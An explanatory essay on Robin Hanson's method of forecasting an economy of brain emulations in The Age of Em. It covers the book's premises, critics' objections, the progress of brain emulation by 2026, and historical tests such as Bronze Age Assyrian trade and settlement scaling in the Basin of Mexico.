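# Using Economics, Sociology and History to Describe Future AI Societies in Detail

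## What the method is and where it came from

Social-science extrapolation describes a society that does not exist yet by assuming one change in technology and using established economics, sociology and history to work out what would follow. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, has taken the method furthest. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes that computer copies of human brains have become cheap and describes the resulting society in about five hundred pages, covering topics from wages and the cooling of cities to religion and swearing at work.

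In its smallest form the reasoning takes three lines:

- Premise: brain emulations (computer copies of particular human brains) are cheap to make.
- Standard theory: when the supply of something grows faster than the demand for it, its price falls.
- Conclusion: wages, which are the price of labour, fall.

Hanson applies textbook supply and demand to the future without altering it. In the book's *Introduction* he calls his method "simple", and each step is. The book is long because he repeats the step many times, often using one conclusion as the starting point for another. If wages are low, programmers' time is cheap, so it is worth having them get more speed out of the hardware. If ems are poor, they probably lean towards the values of earlier poor societies. A mistake about wages would therefore also undermine the conclusions about software and values.

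### Brain emulations

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, add models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. Nobody can yet do this for a human brain.

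In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Hanson for the short version of the idea, and Hanson answered with a comparison from computing. Suppose a useful program runs only on an old machine. A programmer can watch what it does, guess how it works and write a new program that does the same. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which is software that makes a new machine look like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. Writing the emulator requires understanding the old machine but not the program. Similarly, the makers of an em would need to know how brain cells handle signals, but not how those cells together produce a mind.

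An em would start out with a person's memories, skills and habits, and its makers could not redesign it much, because they would not understand it. But they could copy it, store it, or run it faster or slower, as with any software. The economic argument depends only on ems acting and working as people do, whether or not they feel anything.

A designed AI, by contrast, is a system that people program or train, such as today's language models. The term "digital mind" covers both ems and designed AIs. The distinction matters because economists and historians have collected their evidence from humans, and an em is much closer to a human than a designed AI has to be.

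### A few terms from economics

A market is in competitive equilibrium when no one can gain by changing what they buy, sell or produce at current prices. If bakers are making unusually high profits, other people open bakeries until the extra profit is gone, and the market is then in equilibrium. An economist who knows the costs can therefore estimate prices without tracking individual decisions. Hanson relies on this constantly, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

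A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker alive or running, which means food and shelter for a person and computer hardware rental, energy and cooling for an em. An economy is in Malthusian equilibrium when growth in the number of workers has pushed wages down to this level. The term comes from Thomas Malthus, who wrote about population and poverty around 1800. Hanson points out that most humans before the industrial era lived on such wages. An em on a subsistence wage is poor only in the sense that it has little to spare, and it need not be hungry, ill or in pain.

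Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. For steady growth, it is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, so an economy that grows at 4.3% a year doubles in roughly 16 years.

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, that farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and that the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He said in an interview for Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests* (2016) that each change between modes took less than one doubling time of the old mode and left the economy doubling at least fifty times faster.

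### From Moravec to *The Age of Em*

The idea of an economy of minds in computers is older than Hanson's work on it. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) imagined human minds moved into machines and living beside artificial intelligences in a vast computer network. They trade their labour for memory space and computing cycles in something like a free market. Some act as agents on commission and others as banks. Those that cannot earn enough to support themselves shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

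Moravec outlined the economics but did not derive wages or growth rates from it. His calculations concern how many cities of human-scale minds the atoms of the solar system could store. He expected the human minds to compete poorly with leaner AIs because they would be simulating bodies as well. He thought they would replace their own mental parts with bought programs until nothing recognisably human remained, and social scientists have little to say about what comes after that.

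Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, avoided the difficulty by supposing that designing intelligence from scratch stays very hard, so people learn to copy brains before they learn to build minds. ("Upload" was the common word for an em at the time.) There are then no superior AIs to displace the copies, and nobody understands brains well enough to rebuild them. The copies keep human motives and abilities, so theories about humans still apply to them. Most of the later book's argument depends on this assumption.

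The article appeared in *Extropy*, a small futurist magazine. Hanson had done AI research for nine years when he wrote it, and he thanked Moravec, among others, for comments on drafts. He granted that most of the future is hard to foresee, but argued that this scenario was an exception because such a basic change would have clear effects whatever else had happened first. The article already contains much of the book in short form, including the argument that workers who can copy themselves will drive wages down, the selection of values that follows, and the politics of living alongside such workers.

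It had less to offer on the speed of growth, which Hanson took up in 1998. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) approached the subject through the supply of and demand for investment capital. A mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), then introduced the idea of growth modes and suggested that the next one might double the economy in anything from one month to four years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted the idea to estimates of world output over two million years. As Hanson revised that paper, his forecast changed. The abstract of the May 2000 revision put the next doubling time in weeks, and by December 2000 he was writing of days. One author working from one history produced this wide range of estimates in under three years, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

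In September 1998 Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), another post, announced a formal model. The paper itself, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is probably the barest example of the method anywhere. Hanson took a standard growth model,

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}$$

in which output *Y* depends on the level of technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*. The exponents describe how strongly output responds to each input. Then he let labour come from two sources:

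$$L = H + U$$

Here *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it. While such machines are too expensive to build, *U* is zero and wages rise with output per person, as in the familiar economy. Once they are cheap enough to build, wages fall with the price of computers, and in his main numerical example the economy grows about ten times faster. The algebra is the same whether *U* consists of ems or designed AI. It treats all labour as interchangeable, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks.

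Ten years later Hanson combined the two lines of work in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The history of growth modes suggested that another jump was possible, and ems were his candidate for its cause. He argued that better farming or mining could not cause such a jump, since each is only a small part of a modern economy. But about two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages, which pay for human time and attention, so a cheap replacement for human workers would affect nearly everything.

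*The Age of Em* followed in June 2016, and a revised paperback with 18% more text and 42% more citations came out in June 2018. In a later workshop talk for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, Hanson again described the project as using supply and demand to apply standard academic consensus to cheap emulations. Hanson (2026), in *The Age of EM*, presented the subject again at the institute's event in Puerto Rico, under the book's old subtitle.

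### The emulation society in brief

Hanson summarized the society for Paula Klein in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), and the book describes it in more detail. Ems do almost all the work. Humans have retired and are rich as a group because they own part of a booming economy. They have most of the Earth to themselves, since the ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where they live and work mostly in virtual reality, typically at a thousand times human speed. Most ems descend from between a few hundred and a thousand exceptionally productive people. All the copies of one person form a clan with a single name and a shared reputation, and teams that work well together are often copied together. At any moment, most ems are "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Longer-lived ems are mostly past a subjective fifty, near the age of peak productivity. They work perhaps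 twelve hours of each subjective day for wages close to subsistence, and retire to a slower speed after a subjective century or so. They are more religious than people in rich countries today, more respectful of hierarchy and less interested in travel and leisure. The economy doubles every few weeks. The era may last only a year or two by the calendar, which is one or two thousand years of experience at a thousandfold speed, and Hanson does not claim to know what comes after it.

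### What the method claims to give

Hanson's predictions are conditional. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he explained that he divides the future into scenarios, defines each by a set of assumptions, and predicts only what follows from them. He did not promise Horgan that ems will arrive. He thought a scenario deserved its own book if it had at least a one percent chance of happening, and that this one did. He was less careful with Klein, calling it "a likely scenario", which implies a probability well above one percent. A low probability would make the book less useful to read, but it would not affect how well its conclusions follow from its premises.

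The condition also includes more than "ems are cheap". It includes the competitive markets, the light regulation, and the absence of any successful worldwide limit on copying. Hanson assumes no such limit because he wants to know what happens "if no special effort is made to avoid it", as he says in a passage that Econlib reproduces. When he could not tell which value of some quantity was most likely, he sometimes chose a simple one that made further analysis easier. The result is a baseline scenario, a detailed picture derived from a stated premise that serves as a reference point for judging variations. A reader who expects strict regulation of copying can start from the baseline and ask what changes.

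The growth-mode argument does not fit this description. It extends a historical pattern without reference to any particular technology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson restated the argument and said the model suggests a change, within a century or so, to an economy that doubles every month or faster. This is a hedged forecast about the actual world, and it could fail even if everything he derives about ems is sound.

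The method does not yield recommendations either. "I'm not advocating for this world," Hanson told Klein. In a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he says a "no-action baseline" helps people see what they might do to change the outcome. His work does contain some advice. In the 1994 article he urged politicians to tax uploads rather than ban them if they had to act, and in the book he favours faster research on modelling brain cells. Such advice requires a judgement about which outcomes are good, which supply and demand cannot provide, so a reader could accept the whole description and want the opposite policy.

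### Why the book is the test case

A critic and a supporter of *The Age of Em* both considered Hanson's method of reasoning from his premise, not only whether ems are possible. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), had high hopes for a social science of the future. He was ready to suspend his disbelief in the technology if Hanson reasoned from it rigorously, but he complained that Hanson did not. Bayesian Investor, in a favorable blog review also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), praised Hanson for using the academic literature to give fairly ordinary answers to questions that frighten off mainstream academics, but thought the book too conservative to deal with later eras, when stranger minds than ems might dominate.

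Hanson told Klein that he hoped experts in each field would read the book and say publicly whether it was mostly a reasonable application of their field's basic results. Few works about the distant future could be tested this way, because few writers state their premise and then explain which ordinary theory supports each detail.

Ems are also about the most favourable case for the method. They are copies of people, so what social scientists have learned about people is most likely to apply to them. If the derivations fail for ems, they are unlikely to work for AIs that aren't copied from human brains. Success with ems would be weaker evidence that the method works for designed AIs, which may not share the motives and limits that make ems predictable.

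## Fixing the premise and the limits of the question

In a recorded talk on the book, Hanson says most futurists either extend current trends, such as falling fertility, or guess which new technologies will arrive and when. He asks instead what a disruptive technology would do to the rest of society once it arrived. He thinks few people try this because the futurists who know the technology mostly come from the physical sciences and doubt that social science contains real knowledge. Before social science can help, though, someone has to choose the technology, the period to describe, and what to leave unchanged.

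### One technology, one period

In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson guesses that the next change as large as farming or industry will come from machines that can replace human workers wholesale, and that the first such machines will be ems. He keeps everything else as close as possible to what scientists already accept about physics, economics and human psychology. Because the premise contains only one new thing, a reader who finds a conclusion strange has a fair chance of tracing it back to its source.

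Hanson describes the early em era, after its inhabitants have grown used to it. He skips the transition on purpose. In the talk, he says that people in the middle of a great change are anxious and do not know where they are going, so their behaviour is harder to predict than that of people who have settled into a way of life. He also stops at the end of the em era. Daniel Kokotajlo called the scenario "very incomplete" for this reason, in a comment under Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016). Kokotajlo argued that if far superior designed AI follows two years of ems, the fate of both humans and ems depends on what comes next. Hanson does not really disagree. He told his audience to worry less about whether ems would leave retired humans in peace than about not knowing what happens afterwards.

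Hanson also ignores whether an em is conscious and whether a copy of someone is still that person. He calls both questions fascinating, but people have debated them for decades and neglected what would actually happen. Caplan, writing at Econlib, doubted that Hanson had stayed neutral. He argued that a writer who was really agnostic about em minds would have given about half the book to biological humans, rather than about 2%. His complaint about emphasis is fair, but it doesn't affect the economic analysis.

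### Hanson's rules and his reasons

Hanson asks an unusual question but otherwise applies academic consensus and tries not to be creative or contrarian. The few earlier writers on em society mostly described heavens and hells or tried to invent new social sciences for a new era, and nobody can check an invented science against past cases. Hanson goes field by field, takes the results that are easy to apply, and moves on when a subject gets complicated. He compares this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. His picture is therefore most detailed on the parts of em life where theory is easiest to use, which may not be the parts that matter most.

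He describes what is likely rather than what would be good, and his reason comes from economics. In a world where no one is in charge, things can happen that nobody likes, and a writer looking for the best outcome will tend to miss them.

The most important assumption is strong competition with little regulation. Hanson makes it partly for convenience, since he considers supply and demand the economist's best tool, and it works best with many buyers and sellers and few restrictions. A better reason, given in the *Introduction*, is that partial limits on reproduction favour whoever is best at evading them, so only strong worldwide control could stop competition from shaping the population. Hanson thinks people are far from able to coordinate on that scale. The book's chapter summaries add that controlling copying would take heavy surveillance.

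Alexander accepted competition as a premise but objected to Hanson's frequent assumption that strong competition leads to efficient institutions. For example, Hanson suggests that ems may make decisions with prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades. Alexander thought this was a great way to introduce readers to prediction markets but a dangerous way to forecast. Today's economy is also fairly competitive, and Hanson's campaign for those markets has had mixed success.

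### Three technologies and a sealed copy

Making an em requires three technologies: a scanner that captures chemical as well as spatial detail, models of how each type of cell responds to signals and changes its internal state, and fast parallel computers cheap enough to run the full emulation. Hanson guesses in the talk that all three could be ready within about a century. The timing depends on how much detail the models need, since a fairly simple description of each cell would take much less work than tracking individual molecules.

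In his 1994 article, Hanson gave a physical argument that good enough models exist. The parts of a brain are finite and interact locally, and a brain keeps working when slightly disturbed, so small errors in modelling each part should not stop the whole from working. He did not claim that the models would be easy to find, and he expected the first failures to go mad, for instance because their makers had mishandled the hormones that regulate emotion. When Horgan asked how engineers could emulate brains that scientists can't explain, Hanson replied that explanation is a matter of degree. Biologists partly understand how muscle, bone, blood and skin work, and a partial understanding of the brain may be enough to emulate it.

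An em's makers do not know how brain cells produce a thought, so nobody can combine one person's musical skill with another person's memory of a Christmas holiday.

Hanson can apply social science to ems, which are computer emulations of human brains, because he assumes they can be copied but barely redesigned. An em of an accountant starts with an accountant's habits, gets tired, likes company and responds to pay, so research on human workers applies to her from her first day. A designed AI may do the same accounts without any of those traits.

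*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction more precise. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Hanson needs emulation in this sense because nobody has ever observed people living at a thousand times normal speed among thousands of their own copies. Human data can guide predictions about such a life only if the causes of human behaviour still operate in it.

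### Emulation before designed AI

The book keeps the order of events from Hanson's 1994 article, in which ems arrive before human-level designed AI. He reasoned that computers might match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. He defined "human-level" in economic terms, so machines fall short of it as long as removing human labour would cut output by a substantial fraction, even though they may beat people at many tasks. While that holds, a copied worker is valuable and investors will pay to scan brains. If designed AI reaches human level first, ems enter a market in which machines already do the work, perhaps more cheaply.

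Hanson later estimated the delay by asking AI researchers with at least twenty years of experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In the century Hanson allows for emulation, designed AI would cover 25 to 50% of the distance, which fits the claim in the chapter summaries that the field will be less than halfway when ems arrive.

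### Alexander's review and Hanson's reply

Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, highly recommended the book. He summarized its reasoning about copying, wages and growth without disputing it, and wrote that "all of it makes sense" about some of its strangest predictions. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander had accepted nearly every claim within the book's main focus. Hanson counted two disagreements, over how likely the premise is and how valuable the em civilization would be, and described both as side topics on which he claimed less expertise.

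On likelihood, Alexander accused Hanson of using a double standard. Hanson concedes in the book that AI researchers generally expect human-level AI in under fifty years, sooner than he expects ems. He set aside the surveys showing this in favour of informal conversations, yet for emulation he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Hanson had also argued that more research money would not speed AI up much, but Alexander found that the study he cited concerned public funding and crop yields. Alexander also argued from history that biology is hard even to imitate, which is why engineers built cars without copying muscle and aeroplanes that did not flap. He noted that in 2016 AI programs could beat chess grandmasters, while emulation researchers were still struggling to make a simulated worm wriggle.

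His other objection was at first about value. He granted that ems might be happy, well fed and fully employed, but pointed out that the same is true of the people in *Brave New World*. He then predicted that employers would alter em minds with the equivalent of precisely aimed stimulants, suppress their interest in sex, and perhaps take control of their reward centres. Workers would then be unable to think about anything except the task. He saw almost no interesting difference between that world and an economy of mindless machines trading with one another.

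Hanson replied that Alexander, himself a workaholic with a demanding job and a prolific blog, values leisure so highly that he cannot see worth in people absorbed in their work. He also answered the prediction, arguing that competitive firms would repair and reuse most of the human mind instead of stripping it out, because breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and office politics help people get things done together. He limited this claim to the early em era and offered no long-term assurances. He did not defend the ordering assumption in the reply.

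Hanson's count of two side issues is a little generous to his book, because how far firms would alter em minds is a question about what happens once ems are cheap, which is the book's main subject. The chapter summaries already allow for a thousand useful "tweaks" by the time wages have fallen. A commenter under Hanson's reply argued that if a modified em did the same work on 10% less processing power, its copies could take over an entire industry, so research into further tweaks would be very profitable. Strong competition therefore makes it less likely that ems would stay sealed, and the human data is a safe guide only while the alterations stay small.

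### Brain emulation in late 2026

Ten years later, the evidence on ordering favours Alexander, though scanning has advanced quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a map of the adult male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of checking by hand.

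The next step is a full map of a mouse brain. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that this would cost at least $7 billion and take up to 17 years. He now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy and AI that traces neurons. In humans, researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of brain at the resolution needed to see synapses, the contacts between neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that sample. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a synapse-level map of a whole human brain as far beyond present technical and economic reach.

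Cell models are further behind, as the leading model of the fly brain shows. Philip Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024, and *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how it works. Each model neuron adds up incoming current, fires at a threshold and resets. The wiring and the number of contacts come from the map, but the thresholds and time constants are the same for every neuron because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When the researchers switch on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. When they activated the corresponding cells in live flies, some of the model's predictions held and others failed.

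In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems attached a model of this kind to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The September map prompted more demonstrations, in which virtual flies played video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had learned one track of the game and hardly used its visual input.

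The biggest gap for Hanson's purposes is learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on LessWrong, notes that most emulation work so far freezes the strength of connections between neurons. A frozen model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it cannot form new memories. Researchers cannot easily measure the rules by which these connections change, because the methods that resolve a synapse destroy the tissue, which rules out following it over days. An em that cannot learn could not be trained for a job, and probably could not finish an hour's work as a spur.

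The memo also estimates that one em at human speed would need computing power equivalent to 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, a standard AI processor. It cites a forecast of 100 million worldwide by the end of 2027, enough for about 5,000 ems if every chip were used. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, those chips could run about five ems at his typical speed, a thousand times human speed. The author made these rough calculations with the help of a language model, so they deserve some caution, but ems would still not be cheap even if the results were off by a factor of a hundred.

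### Designed AI and the reversed order

By Hanson's economic test, designed AI has not reached human level either, since firms still depend heavily on human labour. But it is already useful for skilled work, including work on brains. Within two days of the male fly map's appearance, a graduate student at Georgia Tech had connected it to the game Minecraft, with help only from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model. AI tracing software is also a major reason mapping has become cheaper. Progress in AI therefore speeds up emulation, whereas Hanson treats the two as separate lines of research, one of which finishes first. If ems arrive soon, designed AI will probably already be very capable.

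Schons expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, but not the next few years. The LessWrong memo puts human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. It argues that even with superintelligent help, an emulation would take roughly another year or more, because laboratories would still have to slice, stain and image real tissue. These are two people's judgements, and a long stall in AI or an enormous investment in neuroscience could prove them wrong. Still, it now looks unlikely that emulations will arrive before human-level AI, as Hanson assumed they would.

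### If the premise is unlikely

Hanson allowed that his premise might be wrong. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% without assuming that they held. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, those figures would suggest about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, which is hard to defend in 2026.

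The book's value now depends more on which of its conclusions require a human brain. Several that Hanson lists in his talk apply to any worker that is a computer file. Such a worker can be copied, can travel at the speed of light, can last as long as someone maintains it, and does not die if nature does. His basic wage argument also applies to these workers. His predictions about ems' religion, love affairs and need for rest require a human mind, so they lose most of their value as forecasts if designed AI does the work.

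The em scenario may well still pass the one percent test that Hanson gave Horgan. He had in mind a hundred books on different scenarios, with betting markets to estimate the chances of each. *The Age of Em* is one such book, and hardly anyone else has been writing the others. Hanson tried to add another, offering in a proposal published by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, to spend three years on the same kind of analysis for AI that people build by steadily accumulating software.

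## Choosing theories that have held across very different societies

After fixing the premise, a forecaster has to decide which parts of social science still apply. In the podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, Wright asked Hanson whether social science has any immutable laws. Hanson disliked the word "immutable", since a law can stay true for centuries only because the circumstances it depends on never change. The em scenario changes many circumstances at once, so he looks for laws that hold over a wide range of conditions.

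Hanson's first candidate is competition, which shaped even organisms too simple to notice one another. Creatures with senses, memory and some way of choosing came later, and decision theory describes how they would choose well. Game theory applies once creatures can guess at each other's plans. Humans have added language, law and organizations. Hanson expects all of these to persist because they help their owners compete.

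### Four classes of regularity

That ordering covers broad theories, but *The Age of Em* makes many specific claims. These fall into four classes, according to how much of the present world must stay the same for them to remain true.

Physical and accounting limits depend on almost no assumptions about a society. One example is the claim in the book's chapter summaries that ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A person reacts in about a tenth of a second, so such an em reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a signal to travel 15 kilometres and back. No law or custom can change this. Accounting limits are just as firm. A worker who rents hardware, for example, cannot keep spending more than it takes in.

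Results about competition and selection hold when many agents want something scarce and those who do badly drop out. Hanson gives the example of a wave of colonists leaving Earth as fast as they can. Their tastes may vary, but the ones at the front will be those who do whatever it takes to get there. He generalizes that a forecaster has to know what rich creatures want to predict what they will do, but can predict poor creatures mostly from what they need to survive. He therefore thinks he can say more, in some respects, about ems than about human society fifty years from now, which will probably still be rich. The rule requires real rivalry, enough time, and nobody powerful enough to stop the competition.

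Behavioural parameters are measurements of how people act, such as how many more hours they work when pay rises. The estimate that ems work perhaps twelve hours a day depends on them. A parameter may reflect human biology or only the society where it was measured, and a single measurement is not enough to tell which.

Some rules depend on particular institutions. One person, one vote can work among humans because nobody can create ten thousand adult supporters the week before an election, as an em clan could. According to the chapter summaries, "one em one vote" therefore works badly. They suggest weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring.

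Hanson told the Los Angeles Review of Books that when he cannot explain a practice, he assumes it exists for some reason and will continue in its most obvious form. Because people swear today, for example, he expects their descendants to swear too. This is a sensible first guess, but someone who doesn't know the reason for a practice can't tell when that reason is about to disappear.

Most conclusions mix several classes, and they are only as secure as their weakest premise. Caplan, for example, argued at Econlib that simple standard theories cannot even start the analysis, because everything depends on which people get emulated and no standard theory covers that. He expects employers to copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90% of Hanson's details wrong. Competition is part of the answer, since owners will copy whoever earns them the most, and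 according to the chapter summaries, low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. But competition alone cannot settle whether a docile worker earns more than an ambitious one, which is a question about behaviour.

### Trade among Assyrian merchants

Historical tests can show which regularities have survived large changes. One of the best tests concerns the gravity model of trade, in which two places trade more if they are large and less if they are far apart. Economists had fitted the model to data going back to the mid-nineteenth century, and *Trade, Merchants, and the Lost Cities of the Bronze Age* (Barjamovic, Chaney and colleagues, 2019) fitted it to records almost four thousand years old.

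The records are clay tablets from Kaneš, in what is now central Turkey, where Assyrian merchants dealt in tin, cloth, copper and silver. A fire destroyed their houses around 1840 BCE and sealed many of the archives in place. The researchers searched about 12,000 texts by computer and found 2,806 tablets that named at least two cities. They read them all and kept the 198 that described actual shipments or journeys, which gave them 391 trips among 25 cities. Historians know where fifteen of the cities were, but not the other ten.

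The tablets rarely give the value of a cargo, so the model works with counts of trips. It assumes that merchants buy wherever a good is cheapest after transport. The expected share of city *j*'s incoming shipments that come from city *i* is then

$$\text{share}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_i D_{ij}^{-\zeta}}{\sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k D_{kj}^{-\zeta}}$$

where *D* is distance, *α* is a city's general strength as an exporter, and *ζ* describes how quickly trade falls off with distance. Using only the cities with known positions, Barjamovic and colleagues estimated *ζ* at 1.9, with a standard error of 0.19. Doubling the distance between two cities therefore cut trade by nearly three-quarters.

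The paper calls this surprisingly close to modern estimates, which is true where goods still travel by land through the same region. A study of exports carried overland from Turkish cities today found a value of about 2. Modern estimates for trade in general are typically nearer 1, which means that doubling the distance only halves trade.

As a check, the researchers treated each of the fifteen known cities as lost in turn and used the model to estimate its location. For nine central cities the average error was 40 kilometres, while the average distance between known cities was 223 kilometres. The model placed Hattuš within 3 kilometres of its true position. Estimates were worse at the edges of the network. For Šuppiluliya, one of the truly lost cities, the margin of error was more than twice the circumference of the Earth. The check was a little easier than it sounds, because the researchers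 had already used each known city's true position to estimate *ζ* and to place the truly lost cities. When they re-estimated the positions of the truly lost cities each time, the results were similar but less accurate.

The gravity model of trade held for Assyrian merchants four thousand years ago, when goods travelled by donkey rather than lorry. This tests the model across a large change in technology but a much smaller change in institutions, because Assyrian society already ran on markets. It had private merchants who traded for profit, written contracts, working courts and treaties that protected caravans.

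### Settlements in the Basin of Mexico

Pre-Hispanic Mexico is a harder test, because its cities developed independently of those in the Old World and had no draught animals or wheeled transport. *The Pre-History of Urban Scaling* (Ortman, Cabaniss and colleagues, 2014) examined how the area of settlements there grew with population. *Settlement scaling and increasing returns in an ancient society* (Ortman, Cabaniss and colleagues, 2015) examined what the settlements produced.

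Their theory treats a settlement as a place where people meet. Crossing it costs effort in proportion to its width, which is the square root of its area *A*. The benefit each resident gets from meeting others depends on how densely people live, *N*/*A*, where *N* is the population. If settlements spread until cost and benefit balance, then

$$A^{1/2} \propto \frac{N}{A}, \quad \text{so} \quad A \propto N^{2/3}$$

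Larger towns set land aside for streets. If the street space per person is proportional to the typical spacing between people, total street area grows as the population *N* to the power 5/6. Output is proportional to the number of encounters, which scales as *N*² divided by the street area, so output grows as *N* to the power 7/6. Doubling a town's population should therefore raise output per person by about 12%.

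The data come from surveys that archaeologists made between 1960 and 1975, before Mexico City covered many of the sites. The data cover the period from 1150 BCE to the Spanish conquest. Ortman and colleagues measured public output by the volume of monuments built per year, and household output by the size of houses.

| Quantity compared with population | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent | 95% interval |
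|---|---|---|---|
| Settled area, under 5,000 people | 0.667 | 0.671 | 0.651 to 0.691 |
| Settled area, 5,000 people or more | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.598 to 1.109 |
| Monument volume per year | 1.167 | 1.177 | 1.028 to 1.327 |
| Average house area | 0.167 | 0.190 | 0.083 to 0.298 |

The small settlements fit the theory almost exactly. There were only 22 large ones, and the estimate for them is so uncertain that it would fit several other theories as well. The population figures are a more serious weakness. For most sites, the archaeologists estimated population by multiplying the settled area by a density judged from broken pottery, which guarantees some relation between area and population. Ortman and colleagues reply that where houses survive, counting them gives nearly identical populations.

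The comparison with the 1960 census is the most useful part for a forecaster. The exponent for settled area in the same region was 0.64, close to the two-thirds that the theory predicts for small settlements and clearly lower than the Aztec figure of 0.76. A forecaster who relied on the theory would therefore have done better than one who assumed the Aztec figure still held. The baseline, the area the fitted formula gives for a single resident, rose from about 0.18 hectares in Aztec times to 0.45. The researchers link this rise to better transport, among other changes. Their theory predicts a higher baseline when transport improves, but a forecaster would first have had to predict the improvement in transport.

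Hanson could have used this kind of evidence. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, objected that Hanson's book supports its claim about the continuing benefits of em cities with a popular article on Amazon's data centres. Baum noted that data centres may be large for similar reasons, but that this doesn't mean em cities will be large. Ortman and colleagues offer a mechanism and a test of it. However, their exponents are derived for people walking across flat ground, and would have to be derived again for ems who meet in virtual reality, with signal delay in place of walking.

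### Bargaining and family size

Other regularities seemed just as reliable until researchers tested them in more societies. In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer, so a selfish first player would offer almost nothing. University students in industrial countries typically offer 40 to 50%, and they often reject offers below 20%. These results varied so little between countries that they could be mistaken for a fact about human nature.

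The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, and published their first comparison in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who almost never rejected a low offer, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift creates an obligation, people often rejected offers of more than half the money. Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation with people outside the family. Individual differences such as age, sex and wealth explained little.

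These results also bear on Hanson's rule that wants matter less among the poor. Nearly all of these people were poor by modern standards, yet they bargained very differently from one another. A defender of the rule could plausibly answer that they had to behave differently to survive, since whaling, for example, requires cooperation. But then a forecaster would have to know in some detail how a society makes its living before predicting much about its behavior from its poverty.

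The link between income and family size has reversed over time. In England around 1600, wills show that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Malthus's theory, published in 1798, relied on a similar link, with population growing when living standards rose. During the demographic transition of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, death rates and then birth rates fell across the industrializing world. English women had nearly five children each in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s, although incomes had risen. Richer and better-educated families generally began having fewer children first. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in births was due to falling child mortality, the cost of schooling, women's wages or contraception. A forecaster in 1800 would have had centuries of evidence that richer people have more children, but a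 forecast that this would continue would have been wrong within a few generations.

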